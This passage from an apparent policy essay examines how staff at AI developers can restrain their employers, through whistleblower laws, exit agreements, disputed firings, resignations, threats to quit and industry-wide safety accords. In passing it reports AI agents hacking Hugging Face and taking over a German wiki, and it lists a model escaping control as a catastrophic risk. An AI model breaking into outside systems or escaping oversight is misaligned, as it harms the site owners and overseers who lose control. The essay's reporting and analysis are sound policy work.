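A company's directors can overrule its executives, so the board is the last internal step. But directors meet only occasionally and rely on executives for information. California now requires the largest AI developers to give directors and senior officers a quarterly summary of staff reports, but an urgent warning would need a faster route.

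### Going to a regulator

Someone who reports a danger to a regulator may have to admit her own mistake. Aviation has had a way of dealing with this since the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain a few weeks earlier, but their employer had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

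Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can tell NASA about anything unsafe. Its analysts remove identifying details, then warn airlines and the FAA about the hazard. In return, the FAA will not fine a person who reports within ten days or suspend her licence, though it can still record that she broke a rule. This applies only if the breach was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and if the FAA has not found her in breach of its rules in the previous five years.

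People have sent NASA well over a million reports, so they evidently find the arrangement attractive. Nobody knows how many crashes it has prevented. Because the reports are voluntary, nobody can even work out from them how often a given hazard occurs.

A similar scheme would suit an engineer who realises that she left a test system connected to the internet over the weekend. However, there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a description of a strange incident might identify the company and even the team, whereas an airline report without names could have come from almost any of millions of flights. The body that received reports from AI developers would therefore have to keep many of the details to itself.

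Protection for whistleblowers varies widely. An American who tells OSHA about an ordinary workplace hazard has 30 days to complain of retaliation, and only the government can sue the employer under the law that covers such reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, treats whistleblowers much better. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people since 2012. The average is roughly $5 million each, although a few huge awards may account for much of the total. Awards of that size could compensate a researcher for lost shares, but only if her information concerned a breach of securities law, such as misleading investors about safety.

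### Going public, and the exit agreements of 2024

Publicity can work faster than any official channel, as it did at OpenAI in May 2024. Since 2017 the company had commonly asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise it. If they refused, they risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed, so hardly anyone outside the company knew about it.

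Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left, which put at risk shares that news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. He mentioned this in an online comment on 11 May. Six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox, and according to AIWI, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not take back anyone's earned shares. He apologised and said he had not known about the threat to do so, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it.

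OpenAI then dropped the clause from its standard exit agreement and released former staff from it, except where it bound both sides. More than 500 people may have signed the agreement. In July of that year, Anthropic said it had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since June and would not enforce them in old agreements.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the letter's argument that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signatories asked the companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, create anonymous ways to report, support open criticism, and not punish staff who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Six signed anonymously,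 including four who still worked at OpenAI.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the group called the company reckless but gave few details. That was a fair complaint, since readers could not judge how serious the hidden risks were. But although OpenAI had dropped the clause against criticism, Kokotajlo and others were still bound by the confidentiality agreements they had signed on joining, which required them to keep internal test results secret.

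### Who is protected now, and for what

According to the letter, ordinary whistleblower law "focus[es] on illegal activity", but many of the risks were not yet regulated. California's general statute, the most important one for the big American developers, protects employees who report suspected law-breaking to the government or to someone in the company with authority over the matter. Bullock and Arnold imagine a developer that finds its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could bypass, misdescribes the tests in public, and releases the model. In mid-2025 it was doubtful whether any of this was illegal, so an employee who reported it to the government might have had no protection.

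California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, closes part of this gap. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. These companies may not punish or silence a covered employee who reasonably believes that the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and that happens in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping control. The employee can tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities, her managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give the person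 who reported monthly updates.

The main weakness is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an engineer who builds the product and happens to see the same test result may not. Contractors do not qualify.

She may have another route, because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the company's framework promises two weeks of follow-up tests before a release and managers skip them, they have probably broken the law, so California's general statute should protect any employee who reports it, whatever her job. The misleading statements in Bullock and Arnold's example would probably be illegal now too. A precise framework therefore gives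 staff more protection than a vague one, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people and more dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and it remains a bill. It would protect current and former employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would also protect reports of weak security that could let a foreign state steal a model. No contract could waive these rights, and people who suffered retaliation could sue for double back pay. But the bill covers only reports to government officials or inside the company, and Bullock and Arnold expect that it would not cover fears about highly speculative harms.

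From August 2026, the EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It sometimes protects people who go public, for example when regulators have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The report must concern a breach, but this includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk could itself be a breach.

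British law protects a worker who reports that somebody's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if no law has been broken, as long as she reasonably believes it and thinks that reporting it is in the public interest. Going to the press is harder to defend, because she must usually have told her employer first or have good reason not to, and must act reasonably.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
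|---|---|---|---|
| California's general statute | Employees | Suspected law-breaking | Government, or people in the company with authority |
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the gravest risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and former employees | Specific dangers, weak security, law-breaking | Government, or people in the company |
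| EU AI Act | Staff, contractors, applicants, former staff | Breaches of the act | Employer, regulators, sometimes the public |
| British whistleblowing law | Workers | Danger to anyone's health or safety, law-breaking and some other wrongs | Employer, regulators, sometimes the public |

Serious but legal dangers remain hard to report in California unless they are catastrophic. A chatbot that encourages a few vulnerable users to harm themselves might break no law and fall well short of 50 victims. The hardest case, and the most relevant to racing, is that of a researcher who believes her company is automating AI research too fast for anyone to control the result but cannot point to a broken rule or a specific danger from any one model.

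### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's models came to hack Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

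OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three dismissed employees "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) reports that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The company later spoke of a pattern of misconduct and a serious breach of trust, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

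On 8 October the three replied in a four-page letter addressed to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied any foul play in their dealings with METR, and denied leaking to the news site The Information worries about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared the company would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access.

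Each gave a different account of the reasons. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her that she had looked at an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it but the department had not finished doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems, and that the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

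OpenAI has not published its evidence or said what information each person shared, who received it or which rule that broke. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect. The researchers had criticised the company in public for weeks without losing their jobs. In September Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone, and Korbak wrote that he was glad he could say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. This makes it less likely that OpenAI fired them simply for their opinions, but it might still have treated a less troublesome employee differently for the same breach.

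Whistleblower law has a test for such mixed cases. Under SB 53, an employee first shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. The three might be able to use this test if they had raised a catastrophic danger inside OpenAI, but what they told METR would not count. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research institute LawAI who co-wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably should not be one.

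Whatever the truth about the firings, they may make colleagues more cautious. An employee who answers an auditor's questions has to decide on the spot what she may reveal, and she now knows that a mistake could get her fired. OpenAI could lower that risk by listing in writing what each auditor may see and naming someone to approve anything else. Staff and the company could then both show whether a disclosure had been within the rules.

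### DeepMind's ban on criticism for life

Sofia Liguori was a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London who worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, describes how she came to see her work as "the nice face of the devil" while Google provided cloud computing to the Israeli state. She resigned and published a clause from DeepMind's employment contract for researchers that barred them for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. She told Steinhorn that she had found no other leading AI developer with a clause as restrictive.

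Her case concerned military work more than catastrophic risk, but the clause applied equally to both. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that DeepMind staff warned the clause could silence people worried about AI safety. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports Google's reply that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires. Researchers wanted the old contracts changed too. Steinhorn reported that by 1 December the company was looking to amend them retroactively, though it is unclear whether any existing employee has received a new contract yet.

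A British court would not have enforced the clause against a whistleblower who made a protected disclosure, because the law cancels any contract term that prevents one. But most criticism is not a protected disclosure, so someone who wrote that DeepMind was careless about safety, without revealing a particular danger, could have broken the contract. Even a researcher with a strong legal case would need a lawyer to confirm it. Bullock and Arnold similarly argue that American agreements can deter people through the threat of a lawsuit, even if the company would lose. Google gave up little by removing the clause if it never meant to use it against former staff.

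Outsiders had not spotted the problem. In January 2026 an index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave Google seven points out of ten on whether its agreements leave staff free to blow the whistle on safety. Such ratings depend largely on what companies publish about themselves, so employees' contracts are a better guide.

### What should stay secret

Some confidentiality is plainly necessary because it can protect the public, whereas a ban on criticism protects a company's reputation. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a later fix cannot undo the theft. A description of a security flaw is also dangerous, at least until somebody fixes the flaw. If a law excused every leak made in the name of safety, people selling secrets to a competitor could claim its protection, which is one reason Bullock and Arnold favour limiting protection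 to reports made internally or to the government.

Secrecy also hides failures from people who need to know about them. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and Nolan writes that the company reportedly knew for months but said nothing until independent researchers revealed the takeover. In the meantime, the site's owners could not protect themselves. Close competition gives a company another reason to keep quiet, because it may lose customers if it admits a failure while its rivals' similar failures stay hidden.

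Most warnings do not need the dangerous details. An employee can tell a regulator that her company skipped the tests for biological weapons without including the test questions, or that its models' weights are badly guarded without explaining how to steal them. If the regulator needs more, its technical staff can inspect the evidence on the company's premises. Security researchers handle software flaws in a similar way, telling the maker privately and often allowing about 90 days for a repair before they publish. A developer could disclose incidents on the same timetable, while immediately warning anyone its models had harmed. The weights themselves should never go to the press, even after a delay.

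Sending every report to the government works less well when the government has nobody who can judge a disputed test. Outside evaluators such as METR may understand the problem better, but an employee who approaches one without permission has little legal protection. Lawmakers could approve a few evaluators to receive such reports if they met strict security rules and faced penalties for leaks. An evaluator that received reports from employees at several developers could also warn all those developers about a shared hazard without naming the source, as NASA does for airlines.

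## Petitions, resignations and threats to leave

An employee can report a danger without having any power over what her employer does next. Researchers whom a developer cannot easily replace can also threaten to leave. Staff at OpenAI did this in 2023 to bring back their chief executive, but there is no well-documented case of such a threat making an AI developer slow down.

### When a threat works

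The following example uses invented numbers. Researchers at a developer want four more weeks of safety testing before a release. Each day of delay would cost the company $10 million, so agreeing would cost $280 million. Losing a researcher would cost $5 million, mainly because the next model would be late. The company would rather lose 40 researchers, at a cost of $200 million, than agree to the delay, but it would rather agree than lose 80, which would cost $400 million.

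The managers also have to believe the threat. If 80 people sign a letter but the managers expect only half of them to leave, they expect to lose $200 million and refuse. A threat works when

*n* × *p* × *L* > *C*

where *n* is the number of people who sign, *p* is the share the managers expect to leave, *L* is the cost of losing each one, and *C* is the cost of the concession. With 80 signatories, the managers would have to expect more than 70 per cent to go. With 200, anything above 28 per cent would do.

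Scarcity matters because it raises *L*. If the company could replace each researcher for $200,000, even 1,000 departures would cost it less than the delay.

Competition raises *C*. Suppose a rival would win customers worth $500 million during the four weeks. The concession would then cost $780 million, and the company would refuse unless it expected to lose more than 156 people, compared with 56 before. A close race can also make each departure more expensive, because a delay hurts the company more when a rival has its own model ready. Competition could therefore strengthen or weaken a threat, depending on which cost rises faster.

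The company could also pay people to stay. A bonus of $1 million for each of the 80 signatories would cost $80 million, much less than either the delay or the departures. Google similarly raised pay at DeepMind in 2017 after the founders tried to break away. A threat to leave over safety therefore works only if enough of the people making it would turn down the money.

Staff can also misjudge how much the company needs them. The New York Times Tech Guild, a union of the newspaper's technology workers, held a well-organised strike on Election Day that failed to disrupt operations. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), an interview with the organisers JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, uses the strike to illustrate that software, unlike a factory, often keeps running when workers walk out. An AI model that customers already use would also keep running, at least for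 a while, so researchers who leave would mostly set back work on the next model.

### Protests and letters since 2018

The table compares six cases in which staff tried to change a company's decisions, or drew public attention to them.

| Case | What staff wanted | Who took part | Cost of agreeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | An end to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract | About 4,000 signed a letter and about a dozen resigned | A small contract that might have grown | Google did not renew the contract |
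| OpenAI, November 2023 | The chief executive's return | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Little for the company, but most directors lost their seats | He returned within five days |
| Google, 2024 | An end to an Israeli government contract | Dozens joined sit-ins | Google's share of $1.2 billion | Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract |
| Google and OpenAI, 2026 | Limits on military use | Over 1,000 signed one letter and over 600 another | Pentagon business, and perhaps the government's goodwill | Both companies signed contracts anyway |
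| Anthropic, September 2026 | Coxon made no formal demand | One researcher resigned | Not applicable | Worldwide publicity |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Support for regulation | Unknown | Stricter rules, but no immediate delay | OpenAI backed two bills, and its president dropped a donation |

Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage. The contract was reportedly worth at least $15 million at first, which was tiny for Google, but internal emails suggested it could grow to $250 million a year. The signatories were only about 5 per cent of Google's staff, but the company could satisfy them cheaply. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, a pledge that lasted until 2025. The protest did not stop the project. Lovely reports that Palantir, a data company, took over the work, and that the Pentagon later used Maven to run Anthropic's AI in classified settings.

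Google's contract with Israel, which it shared with Amazon, was much larger. The staff who occupied Google offices in April 2024 were a tiny fraction of the workforce, and the company evidently thought it could manage without them. Google said that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity, but some of those dismissed denied this.

Companies have also become better at resisting such campaigns. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets It! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, Abdalla counts the cancellation of Dragonfly, Google's planned search engine for China, among the successes of worker protest. But Abdalla finds that such successes have become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more often and sign contracts that forbid them to cancel under pressure from staff.

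The job market changed too. Tan told Jacobin that technology companies used to offer perks and live up to their employees' progressive values because unhappy employees could quickly find other jobs. After interest rates rose in 2022, companies became less willing to spend on staff, and their layoffs affected AI ethics teams, among others. Leading AI researchers remained scarce, but most Google employees are not in that group.

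In early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 at OpenAI signed a letter opposing the use of their companies' models for mass surveillance of Americans and for killing without human oversight. Later, over 600 Google employees asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work altogether. Lovely describes both letters as appeals and mentions no threat to resign. Google and OpenAI each agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI for classified work.

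Refusing would have been risky. When Anthropic insisted on guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Trump administration labelled it a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously applied only to companies linked to hostile states. Curi reports that Anthropic's researchers complicated its later attempts to reach a deal. It is unclear how much the researchers influenced the original refusal, which the company's leaders may have wanted anyway.

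### The letter that restored a chief executive

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the following week, almost all the staff had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that he would return, and three of the four directors who had remained after his dismissal left the board.

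Every term in the formula favoured the staff. Nearly all of them had signed, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered jobs to anyone who left. Giving in would not have delayed a product or lost the company a customer.

The staff also had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. If the same employees threatened to leave unless the company slowed down, they would be acting against their financial interests.

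The episode is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants staff to restrain a developer. OpenAI's unusual structure let its directors put the company's mission ahead of profit. Their main power over the chief executive was to fire him, and when they did, the staff threatened to leave and forced most of them out within days. The board had not said the dispute was about safety, and the staff may have been right that the directors had handled it badly. Even so, the same threat could defeat a board trying to stop a dangerous release, especially if the release would make the staff rich.

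### Researchers' influence on OpenAI's politics

Researchers may also influence a company without a formal threat. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits of AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised.

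It is much less certain that the researchers caused these changes. Researchers and employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers, but people tend to overstate their own part in a success. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said what the company saw in its own technology "ultimately drives our policy positions". The company also has a reason to play down staff pressure, since admitting that the pressure had an effect would encourage more of it.

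Unnamed people close to the AI companies gave another explanation, that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. An unnamed source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

The donation is probably the best example of researchers' influence, because they had criticised the group that lost the money. It was also a very easy concession, since Brockman kept $25 million and no model release was delayed. Supporting the two bills could prove harder for OpenAI if audits delay releases, but the company may also prefer rules that its rivals have to follow.

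### What Coxon's resignation achieved

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early stages of training models, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for regulation, agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

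Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, responded to the resignation by saying that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his estimate that AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

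Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to "cut corners". He had been there for only four months, after working at OpenAI, so he may have missed problems that longer-serving staff knew about. He warned mainly about the future and reported no specific failure, so a regulator would find it hard to act on his warning.

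Other researchers had resigned with less effect. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate users. Coxon's accusation was blunt and easy to understand, whereas Sharma did not say exactly why he was leaving. The public was also more willing to believe Coxon because he resigned just after a summer in which AI models had broken into real companies' systems.

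Nobody has shown that Anthropic delayed or changed a model because Coxon left. He had not made his departure conditional on anything, and he had no bargaining power over the company once he resigned. His resignation worked as publicity, which might eventually affect Anthropic through voters and lawmakers.

### Quitting or staying

The columnist Matthew Yglesias thinks most people assume that anyone who really believed AI could kill everybody would stop building it, so they dismiss warnings from people who still work at AI companies as marketing or politics. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* (2026), he argues that Coxon got everyone's attention by resigning, as an ordinary person would expect of someone with his beliefs. Yglesias is less sure that all worried employees should do the same. The hundredth resignation would probably be much less newsworthy than the first.

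Some people think the main reason to quit is moral. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that a person needs an extremely good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is Alexander's term for the view that worried employees should quit and worried companies should stop, whatever their competitors do.

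Alexander opposes that view, although he supports a worldwide pause. He thinks a pause probably won't happen, and in that case he wants the most careful companies to be ahead of the others and to employ careful people, so that they can use their lead to make the most dangerous systems safe. That fallback plan fails if all the worried employees quit. Mowshowitz accepts that the plan could fail if everyone left, but he thinks a reasonable number of resignations would make a pause more likely and might help even if the race continued.

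Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the fallback plan itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that it amounts to saying that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it first. People at several companies can believe they are the good guys at the same time, and if they do, all of them speed up and none gets the long lead that the plan requires. Alexander's argument is stronger if one company really is more careful and already has a large lead, but that company's employees are poorly placed to judge whether it is more careful.

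Another argument for staying is that somebody less concerned about safety would take the job. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind can easily find equally talented engineers who do not care about the risk of human extinction. On this view, an alignment researcher who leaves makes the company's safety work worse without slowing the company down. Halberstadt adds that she has far more influence inside the company than outside.

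These two claims are in tension. If a company can easily replace an employee, it has little reason to do what she asks. She may still do good by choosing better research projects, but her threat to leave will not stop a release. An employee whom the company cannot replace has influence, but the company also gains more from her work. Her case for staying therefore depends on whether she uses that influence, and it is weak if she helps build each new model for three years without asking for a concession.

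When worried researchers resign one at a time, fewer remain to join a later threat to leave. In the invented example, suppose that 40 of the 80 worried researchers quit over a year and the company replaces them with people who are not worried. If the remaining 40 then threaten to leave, the company expects to lose only $200 million and refuses the extra testing. A contributor to *Unions for AI safety?* similarly argues that when people move to a more careful company, fewer people who share their concerns remain at the others.

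Staff could instead agree in advance to leave together. Halberstadt recommends that people publicly state their red lines before taking a job and coordinate with colleagues if they resign. A stronger version would be a written pledge to resign if the company crossed a stated line, such as releasing a model without finishing the tests its policy required. So that nobody had to go first, a trusted outsider could collect signatures in confidence and tell the company only how many people had signed, or make the pledge binding only once 100 people had signed.

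The pledge would be hard to word. Few people would give up millions of dollars over a minor breach, but a pledge that covered only a catastrophe would take effect too late. The company would also look for ways to comply with the letter of the pledge while continuing to race. And each person would still be tempted to stay and let the others resign.

### Shares, beliefs and rival employers

Much of the pay at AI developers comes as shares that vest, meaning that employees fully own them only after staying for a set time. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and that he left two months short of that. He still had shares in OpenAI. Someone who has been at a company for two years usually has more shares due to vest in the next few months, so they would give up shares whenever they left.

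Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, which affects staff leverage. Before the sale, employees who hold valuable shares but cannot easily sell them have a strong reason to avoid a public row. That lowers *p*, the share of signatories whom managers expect to leave. But a mass resignation would also do more damage just before a sale, when the company is trying to reassure investors, so *L* rises. After the sale and the usual waiting period of several months, some employees will be rich enough to leave without worrying about money. Managers might then take their threats more seriously, although people who have sold their shares may retire.

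The companies' hiring also makes mass resignations less likely. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with powerful AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. Both companies attract people who believe that a careful developer should be among the leaders in AI, and many who reject that argument never apply. Those who do join don't leave just because they are afraid. According to Fortune (2026), the researcher Sam Marks said that senior employees worry more than junior ones, but that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

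Anthropic's history shows how leaving can make a race worse. Its founders were worried about OpenAI's direction, so they left and started what is now OpenAI's closest competitor. A researcher who moves from one developer to another may have the same effect on a smaller scale, because her old employer slows down while her new one speeds up. Job offers from rivals make a threat to leave more believable, as Microsoft's offer to OpenAI employees did in 2023, but if the employees then join the rival, AI development as a whole may not slow down.

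This matters less for demands that concern one company, such as ending a military contract or banning the firing of people who report dangers. To back a demand to slow the whole industry, employees would have to threaten to stop doing this work anywhere, as Coxon did, and far fewer would be willing to do that. More than 1,000 people signed the Pacing the Frontier statement, but signing it, like signing most petitions, is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a career. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that over 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition in 2026 against the company's use of data from their computers to train AI. Very few of them were probably ready to resign.

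### When AI does the research

Employees' threats to leave will also be less effective if AI models can do their work. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. It does not mean that Anthropic could manage with 26 per cent fewer researchers.

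In the invented example, losing a researcher cost the company $5 million. If AI could do 60 per cent of her work, losing her would cost $2 million. Losing all 80 signatories would then cost $160 million. At that cost, the company would refuse the extra four weeks of testing even if it was certain they would leave, though the same letter would have succeeded a year earlier.

Automation might at first strengthen some researchers' bargaining position. If one person directs AI agents that do the work of ten, and nobody else understands the project, losing her could harm the company more than it used to. The company would depend on a smaller group of people, who would find it easier to agree on a demand. But the company could also more easily pay them to drop the demand, and their advantage would last only until AI could take over directing the agents.

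Lovely expected full automation of AI research to come later than the end of 2026, the date some people in the industry were predicting, but he urged researchers to think carefully about how to use their leverage while they have it. If that leverage is about to fade, delaying a single release would be a poor use of it, because the company could rush the next one once the researchers were replaceable. They would do better to demand commitments that outsiders could enforce without their help.

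## Agreements and rules that bind competing companies

A developer that slows down because its staff insist on it may lose to one that does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI leaders were converging on the view that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no single company could risk slowing down alone. In the two-firm example, resistance at one company mostly helped its rival, but the same resistance at both companies left both better off. The risk of losing to a rival is therefore a reason for staff efforts to reach several companies at once.

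Employees can try to bind competing companies to the same rules in three ways. A union can negotiate one contract with many employers. Many companies can sign a safety agreement that courts will enforce. Or employees of rival companies can jointly press governments for a rule that covers all the companies.

### Bargaining across an industry

In 1964 the Teamsters union signed the National Master Freight Agreement, one of the largest industry-wide contracts, which covered more than 400,000 American truck drivers. A company could not undercut its unionised rivals by paying its drivers less. Companies also faced little competition from new carriers, which needed a licence that a federal regulator granted sparingly. Congress let established carriers set prices together, so they could pass the cost of union wages on to customers.

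Congress opened trucking to competition in 1980. The number of licensed carriers more than doubled in ten years, and most of the new ones had no union. The economist Nancy Rose estimated that union drivers' pay advantage over non-union drivers fell from about 50 per cent to less than 30 per cent. When the Teamsters went on strike over the master agreement in 1994, only about 75,000 people walked out.

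Fatal truck crashes per mile kept falling after 1980, so the contract's decline did not cause an obvious rise in road deaths, though better vehicles and roads could have hidden a small one. The union's contract had depended on licensing rules that kept cheaper rivals out, and it could not survive intact without them.

Non-union newcomers would take longer to appear in AI than in trucking, because a new AI developer needs billions of dollars' worth of computing power, while a new carrier needed a few trucks. But no leading developer has a recognised union today, so the first to recognise one would already have non-union rivals. American law also gives staff no way to make companies bargain together. Staff would have to win recognition at each company separately, and then every company would have to agree to joint talks.

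### The Bangladesh Accord

Hundreds of clothing brands that compete on price accepted the same enforceable safety rules after the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed on 24 April 2013. The collapse killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Large cracks had appeared in the building the day before. A bank and shops on the lower floors stayed closed, but managers of the garment factories upstairs ordered their workers back in.

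Most brands already had voluntary codes of conduct and paid private auditors to check their suppliers. Claeson (2015) argues that this system had failed workers most clearly in Bangladesh. Labour groups had proposed a binding alternative two years before the collapse. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group, Gap took part in the talks during 2011 but refused to sign, and announced its own programme in October 2012. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed in 2012, but the agreement would take effect only when enough other brands had joined, and too few did.

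Three weeks after the Rana Plaza collapse, the agreement had enough signatories to go ahead. International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* lists the first signatories as 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, the number of brands had risen to 220.

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) put a committee in charge, with three seats for unions, three for companies and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. The committee appointed a chief inspector who worked for neither side. It could not interfere with his inspections or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. He had to send each report to the factory's managers and safety committee within two weeks and publish it within six.

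Workers gained several rights that exist separately in other industries. Every supplier needed a safety committee on which workers held at least half the seats. The factory's union chose the members or, if there was no union, they were elected. Workers could refuse to enter a building they had good reason to think was unsafe, without losing pay, and could complain to the inspector in confidence. If repairs closed a factory, its workers kept their jobs and income for up to six months.

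Each brand had to warn any supplier that refused to make repairs and, if the warning failed, stop buying from it. Suppose a factory needs $400,000 of repairs and earns $100,000 a year from each of five brands. If one brand threatens to leave, the factory stands to lose $200,000 over the next two years, so it may prefer to let that brand go. If all five threaten to leave, it stands to lose $1 million over the same period, so it makes the repairs.

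A brand could still have avoided the expense by moving its orders to another country. The Accord therefore committed brands to maintain their order volumes with their main factories for at least two years, as long as the business remained viable. Brands also had to agree to terms that let suppliers afford the repairs. Each brand paid for the inspections in proportion to its purchases, up to $500,000 a year.

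### Enforcement and results

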